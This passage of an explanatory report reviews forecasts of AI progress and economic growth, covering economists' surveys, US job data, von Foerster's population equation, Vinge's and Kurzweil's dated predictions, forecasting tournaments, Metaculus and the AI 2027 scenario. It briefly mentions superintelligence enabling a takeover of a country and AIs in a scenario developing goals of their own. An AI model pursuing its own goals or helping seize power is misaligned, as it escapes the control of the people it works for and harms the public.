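Economists were also much less certain about this scenario than their medians suggest. The typical economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth around 2050. Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' forecasts and found a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%. Some AI experts expected growth far above 10%.

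Direct estimates of AI's effects differ even more, mainly because they assume different kinds of AI. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that realistic near-term adoption would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, raising productivity by less than 1% over ten years. They also cite a model by Korinek in which AGI raises productivity by more than 18% a year, or more than fivefold in a decade. Korinek's estimate is little help in predicting the next few years unless AI can do almost everything by then, in which case Acemoglu's is little help.

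One reader of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, thought 14% was too low. The reader argued that economists imagine AI speeding up existing work, whereas fleets of autonomous robots would eliminate buildings, shifts and layers of management designed around people.

The sample has weaknesses too. The summary refers to "leading economists", but only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, that Karger and colleagues had recruited. Only about 3% of the economists contacted completed the survey. Those who did were younger and more often European than the full group invited, although adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the results. The survey also ended before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem and before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly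 doubled in speed. Economists might now give the rapid scenario a higher chance, but that alone would not change their forecast of what would happen in it.

Some of the researchers involved in the low growth forecasts had considered explosive growth. Halperin and Philip Trammell helped write the survey study, and both have also published on how AI could cause such growth. Economists can think explosive growth is important enough to prepare for without thinking it likely. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement urging economists and governments to "act now to understand the economics of transformative AI". Davidson and his co-authors were among the first to sign.

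### Output, productivity and jobs so far

The US economy showed no sign of explosive growth in the data available to Karger and colleagues. In the five years to 2025, GDP grew by 2.4% a year and productivity by about 1%. The computer boom of the late 1990s raised productivity growth by about 0.65 percentage points, so AI could have a similar effect without making the economy look very different. Labor force participation was about 62% in February 2026, slightly lower than a year earlier.

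More recent job figures are weak but do not show mass unemployment. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0%. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one for every 800 people in the labor force. Construction related to data centers employed 319,000 more people than its earlier trend would suggest. The layoff count excludes jobs that companies stopped filling, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

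Studies of particular groups of workers give mixed results. Karger and colleagues cite a US study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was not linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Another US study found that employment in highly exposed industries had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages in those industries had not fallen.

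Some occupations that once seemed doomed are still growing. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that radiologists' employment and pay are rising, and Narayanan adds that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically. Cheaper scans can lead to more scans, which means more work for radiologists. This extra demand protects their jobs as long as the work includes something AI cannot do. It would offer little protection in the rapid scenario, where AI could do most of the job by itself.

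So far the data fit both positions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects, and those who predict explosive growth expect it only after AI can replace workers much more completely. Faster growth would be strong evidence of economic change, but its absence in 2026 is only weak evidence against explosive growth in the 2030s.

### Work, wealth and political power

Society could change fundamentally even if growth never exceeded 3.5%. In the economists' rapid scenario, labor force participation falls to 55% by 2050. It was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI. The economists' combined forecasts give about a 14% chance that participation would fall below 45%. In that case, most adults would no longer support themselves by working, and governments would have to find another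 way to provide incomes while collecting less tax on wages.

Faster growth would not necessarily raise wages. If workers' share of income fell from 60% to 10% while output increased tenfold, total wages would rise by two-thirds. If their share fell to 5% with the same growth, total wages would drop by a sixth. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources become.

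The rest of the income would go to people who own chips, robots, land and companies. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the richest 10% of households to own 80% of US wealth by 2050, which would make wealth as concentrated as it was in 1939. How much this affected everyone else would depend on taxes and public spending, on which economists and the public disagree. AI-focused retraining, which 72% of economists support, would help little if there were few jobs to retrain for. Only 14% of economists support a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

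Political power could shift because governments and employers would need people less. Workers can strike because their employers depend on them, and rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders. AI systems that did these jobs would remove this check on their power. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that whoever controls superintelligence could take over a country. They think authoritarian states might gain on democracies by investing more of their output in new factories and ignoring environmental rules.

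Governments would also have less time to make decisions. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers could help leaders understand their options, but elections, court cases and negotiations would still take time.

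Power could therefore shift well before the economy is transformed. A government with greatly superior AI could use it for cyberattacks, surveillance or military planning without waiting for millions of businesses to reorganize or for new factories to open. This shift could happen by 2030 even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly through the rest of the economy.

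## How earlier dated predictions turned out

People predicted dates for runaway growth long before today's AI existed. One, 13 November 2026, came from a formula for world population and has just passed. Vinge's predicted range runs through 2030, and Kurzweil's dates are 2029 and 2045.

### Infinite population in 2026

In 1960 the cybernetics expert Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*:

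N = 1.79 × 10^11 ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the divisor approaches zero and N approaches infinity.

In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. The three researchers argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve was typically off by about 7%. Its growth exponent p is 2.01, well above the threshold for a finite-time singularity.

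On this curve, the population always doubles in about half the time left before the final date. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Doubling that fast is impossible because human pregnancy lasts nine months. In Ord's terms, the generation time could not fall towards zero.

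The researchers gave their date a margin of 5.5 years either way. They also calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these margins assume that the growth rate would keep rising with population in the same way. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve that becomes infinite around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well. The original formula, run backwards, puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

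The table compares the formula with mid-year population figures from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World* (2026) and, for 2026, a UN projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Population by the formula | Real population | Yearly growth by the formula | Real yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.62 billion | 4.06 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1993 | 5.56 billion | 5.56 billion | 3.0% | 1.6% |
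| 2000 | 7.01 billion | 6.16 billion | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | about 480 billion | 8.30 billion | 268% | 0.8% |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern dates the formula's failure to around 1993, when the real population began to fall behind its prediction.

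*Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) puts the peak growth rate at just over 2% a year, in 1963. The rate fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s, but the population stayed above the formula's total for almost twenty more years because of the lead it had already built up. Comparing only the totals would have made the theory seem to be doing well long after growth had stopped accelerating.

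Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The 1960 paper had recommended cutting the birth rate to about half, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one proposed way to do so. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to Mapping Ignorance.

In the Hebrew article *יום הדין שלא הגיע* ("The doomsday that did not come", 2026), Avi Blizovsky credits the equation with beating most demographers for decades, but that depends on which demographers it is compared with. The United Nations' *World Population Totals for 1980* lists the UN's past projections. The one from 1951 was 26% too low for 1980, while the equation was 10% too low. But the UN's 1957 projection, made before the equation appeared, was closer than the equation for both 1980 and 2000. For 2000, the projection was off by 2% and the equation by 14%. Most of the UN's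 past projections were within 1% or 2% of later estimates, according to Our World in Data.

### What people wrote when the day came

*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explained that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. Cohen's serious criticism was that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. MacEachern told Gibbs that he doubted the researchers had expected humanity to end that day.

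Rocha (2026), who had discussed von Foerster's paper with him, defends it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Rocha writes that von Foerster wanted to show that population growth could not continue as before, and that people should control it before a shortage of resources did. On this reading, the paper was also a warning against extrapolation, because societies respond to their own growth.

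The paper supports that reading. Its prediction was conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and it was right that such growth had to stop. But a curve of this kind can't show when growth will begin to slow, and the slowdown began within a few years of publication, about sixty years before the curve's end.

Shendruk also collected about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, most of them religious. She concludes that such dates are poor guides to the future but useful for learning what people feared at the time. Her list is weak evidence against AI forecasts, because most of its dates were not based on any measurement. The list could also include only failed predictions, since no one would have survived to record a correct one.

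### Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave a range of years to avoid a deadline that moved forward each year, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation put the singularity in 2021, and that did not happen either.

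Vinge relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop he describes, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in 10 to 40 years (2002 to 2032). A minority thought single neurons might compute so much that the machines of the time were ten billion times too weak. Vinge warned that the software would be hard to write even with enough computing power. He expected many false starts and thought human-level AI would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.

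Several parts of this have held up:

- **The early limit.** No greater-than-human intelligence existed by 2005.
- **Hardware before software.** Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many operations as a human brain performs by adulthood, on Cotra's earlier estimate, yet GPT-4 was worse than people at a great deal of ordinary work.
- **The automation of skilled work.** Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work, and AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

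Vinge was less successful with employment. He thought predictions of real technological unemployment were finally coming true, but US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. He also thought the internet might lead to the singularity before anything else did. The internet has not become a superhuman intelligence, although AI companies trained their language models on text people put there.

Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. The result would be very powerful machines that never "woke up". This sign of failure did not appear. Processor clock speeds did level off at about that time, but the cause was heat, and manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by having chips do more operations at once.

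It is still undecided whether greater-than-human intelligence will exist by the end of 2030. AI has outdone mathematicians on some of their most famous problems, but Vinge meant an intelligence that would drive progress by itself and make human models of the future useless. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, notes that in most of Vinge's stories AI becomes godlike almost instantly once it reaches some threshold. Nothing like that has happened. The abstract of Vinge's essay also makes a stricter claim than his famous window ending in 2030, which is that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. Nobody can judge that claim yet, because it is unclear whether the chips of 2023 would have been enough with better software.

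A prediction of the singularity is easier to declare fulfilled when the term is loosely defined. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) suggests that the singularity may have begun in six days of November 2026. In that week, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation five hours apart. A historian also took 22 minutes to name the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook using GPT-6.2 Astra. These results show how quickly AI's abilities are growing, but not that people have lost the ability to foresee or steer events, which the social sense of the word requires.

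### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. He gets these dates by extending the exponential fall in the price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that a brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second, so ten billion brains would perform 10^26. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. By then, he calculated, the machines built in a single year would have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

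If computing power grows exponentially, moderate errors in estimating how much is needed to match the brain shift the predicted date by only a few years. If computing power per dollar doubles every year and the brain needs ten times as much as Kurzweil thought, the delay is 3.3 years. If doubling takes two years, the delay is 6.6 years. But an error of a factor of ten billion, which some participants in Vinge's workshop thought possible, would add 33 years even with yearly doubling. The method also gives little indication of how long it takes to find the right software.

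Some of Kurzweil's predictions have come true. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Since 1999 he has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI. Most sceptics at the time thought that was absurdly early, but some people who work on AI now forecast an even earlier date.

Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 much more favorably than volunteers did. In 2010 he reviewed the 147 predictions for that year that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and claimed 86% accuracy. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade the same book's predictions for 2009, which he had divided into 172 statements. They judged a little over 40% true or weakly true, and about as many false or weakly false.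 In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. Volunteers judged about a quarter true or weakly true and roughly two-thirds false or weakly false.

Much of the difference can come from how a grader treats the spread of a technology. Kurzweil expected telephones that translated speech to be in common use by 2009. A grader who asks whether such technology existed will be more generous than one who asks how many people used it. Many of the missed predictions, including this one, were too early rather than completely wrong. That is somewhat reassuring about the predicted direction of technology, but it is little help in deciding whether 2029 is the right year.

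### Computing grew, but the economy did not speed up

Kurzweil's economic forecasts did worse than his computing forecasts. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the US policy institute FAI, compares his claims with official data. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year and that its long-term growth would keep accelerating. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short.

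Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, which FAI attributes to the housing bubble, and in 2021, which it attributes to the recovery from the pandemic. The recession that began seven years after the essay was the deepest since the Great Depression. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprints.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s and called it a puzzle. He argues that GDP counts what people pay for a product but misses most of what they gain from it. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times as powerful adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. He also estimates that social media gave American users benefits worth more than $1 trillion in a year but contributed only about $36 billion in advertising revenue.

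This explains at most part of the gap. A trillion dollars was about 5% of US GDP in 2019. If those benefits built up over fifteen years, counting them would have raised growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Other free products would add more, but the total would have to be many times larger, and keep rising faster, to produce the acceleration Kurzweil described. FAI suggests a simpler explanation, that extra computing power brings diminishing benefits, which Princeton CITP also describes. Benefits that don't appear in GDP also bring in no taxes, so they would not help a government pay for pensions and health care.

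The computing trend therefore predicted computing well, AI fairly well and economic growth poorly. FAI also quotes Elon Musk's newer forecast of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, or by about mid-2027. Using a simple statistical model of recent growth, it calculates that even one quarter at an annual rate of 10% would be far outside the normal range, but one at 5% would not.

### Dates that stay twenty years away

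Single cases may be unrepresentative, since people remember the boldest forecasts. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Expert predictions were much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions were much like older ones that had already failed. The data did not support the popular suspicion that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes.

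One possible reason for the 20-year pattern is that 20 years is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away to allow for discoveries nobody can yet describe. If forecasters had been estimating a real date, they should have predicted shorter waits as it approached. The pattern shows that most of them knew little about the timing, but it cannot show that AI is still 20 years away, because a forecast that always says 20 years will eventually be right.

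Forecasts of superintelligence in one to four years do not fit this pattern. During 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates much closer in response to measured results, and so did Patel, so their forecasts are better informed than most in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. They could still be wrong in the same way as the population formula, by assuming that a feedback loop seen in past data will stay as strong.

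### When the sceptics were wrong

A collection of predicted dates mostly records the mistakes of enthusiasts, because people who think something will take centuries or never happen give no date that could have passed by now. A fair comparison of the two sides also has to include what sceptics said computers could not do.

In 1960, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that high-quality automatic translation was out of reach. His example was the sentence "the box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. A translator has to know that "pen" here means a playpen, because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out. He was right that the task required a great deal of knowledge about the world, and the translation programs of his time did disappoint. But he wrongly concluded that a computer could never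 acquire that knowledge. Language models have since acquired it by learning from text, and they now routinely interpret such sentences correctly.

Predictions about games have been both too early and too late. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, a board game with far more possible positions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. The programs that had mastered chess by searching through moves were weak at Go, so Hut was right about the methods of the time. But AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned to judge positions, which a forecast based on those chess programs would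 have missed.

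## What forecasters expect and how accurate they have been

Forecasts of human-level AI now range from 2027 to about 2050. The later dates come mostly from superforecasters and broad surveys of experts, who have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. The earliest come from specialists in AI forecasting, including the *AI 2027* team, which overestimated AI progress in 2025 and underestimated it in late 2026.

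### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI later achieved.

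| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models account for all four results, so the results are not independent. But the chance of all four happening cannot be higher than that of the least likely one, which superforecasters put at 2.3%.

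Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

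Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that always predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

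The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust. It found no correlation between how accurate people had been and how much risk they saw for humanity by 2100. The sceptics' errors on AI tests therefore do not show that people who worry about superintelligence are right. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

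### The expert panel

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

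- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as paying people to do the same work.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

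Those years assume that AGI arrives this century, so they make it look closer than the panelists think it is. An 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, combined with a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, gives a 40% chance by 2050. On the experts' figures, the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057.

The panel expected much earlier progress on METR's tasks. The median year for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon, the length of task an AI completes with 80% success, was 1.5 hours. The three groups expected it to reach 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two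 with more than seven months of the year left. If 80% horizons then kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November, they passed eight hours around October 2026. But METR has changed its tasks since May, so its May and November figures may not be comparable.

An earlier wave had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts made in late 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this was a smaller advance than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

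In 2025 the median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI did so about a year later.

Panelists have raised their expectations slowly. In both 2025 and 2026 they rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The next two waves covered other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covered catastrophes and cybercrime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covered health, wealth and happiness. The panel therefore gave its AGI dates before the METR study of Anthropic that changed many other people's minds.

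### Metaculus and the effect of definitions

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. It has two main questions about when AGI will arrive, one for a "weakly general" system and one for a "general" system. In each case, a single system has to pass every test and, according to The Decoder, be able to explain how it works. The table gives the main criteria and the forecasts as they stood before METR's November findings.

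| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge | 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret | At least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
| Problems | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the exam | 90% of interview-level programming problems in a test called APPS, at the first attempt |
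| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Use a robot to assemble a complicated model car |
| Median date | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The same website's forecast for AGI is therefore three years later when the definition requires a robot. That requirement has little to do with recursive self-improvement, because an AI could take over AI research without being able to build a model car. Longterm Wiki notes that a system might also pass all four tests but be unable to work independently enough to replace employees.

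On a third Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will arrive, defined as an AI that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. The median is 28 months, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 8 months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030. That is ten months before the median date for general AI, although superintelligence is the more demanding standard. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. The few dozen who forecast the world economy five years after AGI expected growth of about 7% a year, far below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

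These dates also move a lot. The Decoder reported that the median for weakly general AI moved in about a year from October 2042 to January 2026, which has now passed. In February 2026, the median for general AI was April 2033, according to a copy of the question at Longterm Wiki. Within months, it moved about two and a half years earlier.

Definitions matter even more in the expert panel. The same superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028 but not to reach AGI until 2047. The panel's definition of AGI covers every desk job, so the date depends on the last job for which AI meets the standard. If AI met it in 2029 for every occupation but one, and in 2045 for the last, AGI would arrive in 2045, even though AI might have transformed the economy long before then.

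Forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. Since August 2026 the *AI 2027* team has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible. Metaculus and the panel forecast what will actually happen, so they have to allow for governments or companies slowing AI down.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most AI forecasts because it put dates and numbers on much of its story. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. At a 50% pace, something the scenario has happen after ten months would really take twenty.

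The largest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading company. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The project averaged its results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives a higher pace, 75%.

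The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, superintelligence would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. The project moved this date to mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase from its earlier estimate came from dropping older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had fared badly. Lifland and colleagues infer from a later METR study of Anthropic that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which would put the actual acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

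The scenario's descriptions have held up fairly well. As described, coding agents started to change programmers' work in 2025, and general assistants that order food or book trips struggled to find users. But one American company had a lead of three to nine months in the scenario, while the real leaders were at most about two months apart. The Chinese government was also supposed to bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, but nothing like that seemed to have happened by August.

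People who grade their own predictions may be generous, as Kurzweil was. The *AI 2027* team at least marked itself down on most of the numbers. One of its lowest scores, 17% for how much AI was speeding up AI research, was disputed in a discussion on Second Thoughts. The team replied that the score was so low mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up.

Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the AI 2027 team tried to choose the most likely course for the big questions, such as timing and government involvement, but had to fill in details it knew were improbable. The team gave the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

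### How the team's dates have moved

In April 2025, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but it was not their median, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained in a note later added to *AI 2027*. The two can be years apart. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2030, when the total chance passes 50%. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the team's change of mind look larger than it was.

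The table gives median dates for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The team's forecast dates moved later in 2025, partly because the team corrected its model and partly because METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The dates moved earlier in April 2026 because coding agents had improved faster than expected, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In July, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). By November, every member of the team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance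 that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Lifland's median moved four years later in 2025, then earlier by most of that amount or more in 2026. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but swings this large mean that a few months of new data can outweigh everything the forecast was based on before, and the next few months of data could do the same.

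### Criticisms of the forecasting model

The model published with *AI 2027* extrapolated the growth of METR's time horizons to the point where AI could do all of a company's coding. In 2025 critics found mistakes in the model, and the team acknowledged several, including that a graph it had circulated did not show a typical run. The replacement, which AI Futures Project released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the first model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Lifland had distrusted the first model from the start and had forecast a superhuman coder in 2030, rather than in December 2028 as the model did.

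Nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. He assumed that time horizons double every four months, so this change alone moved his forecast about six months earlier.

In August the team responded by adding two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method subtracts 1 from the speed-up and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers 2 times as fast, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that AI could replace programmers once the speed-up reached 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. The result depends heavily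 on the starting speed-up. From 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, the growth takes 13 months. From 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, it takes until 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The team acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its views, though its members mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing the inputs.

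The model then underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest on the team, the August version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure, and in these the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. That date relies on a small and extreme part of a model that had just been wrong, for reasons the team could not establish. The team's simpler extrapolations avoid this problem and give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures or reports from Anthropic's staff.

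Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have changed their forecasts too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings, but argues that they cover only the automation of AI research. People who forecast later dates mostly doubt that automated researchers could quickly get the outside data needed to make AI excel at everything else, and METR's study didn't provide evidence on that. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is a separate matter.

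Kokotajlo had addressed part of this in July, when he told Rodriguez that models' need for enormous amounts of data was the strongest remaining obstacle, but that it mattered less in AI research, where companies can generate the data themselves. He also said that every barrier people had named for deep learning had fallen within a couple of years. These arguments support an early date for the superhuman AI researcher, but they do less to answer Tadepalli, whose doubt is about progress outside AI research.

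### Caution or selection

Most forecasters expect later dates than *AI 2027* predicts, perhaps because they are too cautious about anything new. Alternatively, people who work on AI may be unrepresentative, because those who expect it to change everything soon are the most likely to choose that work.

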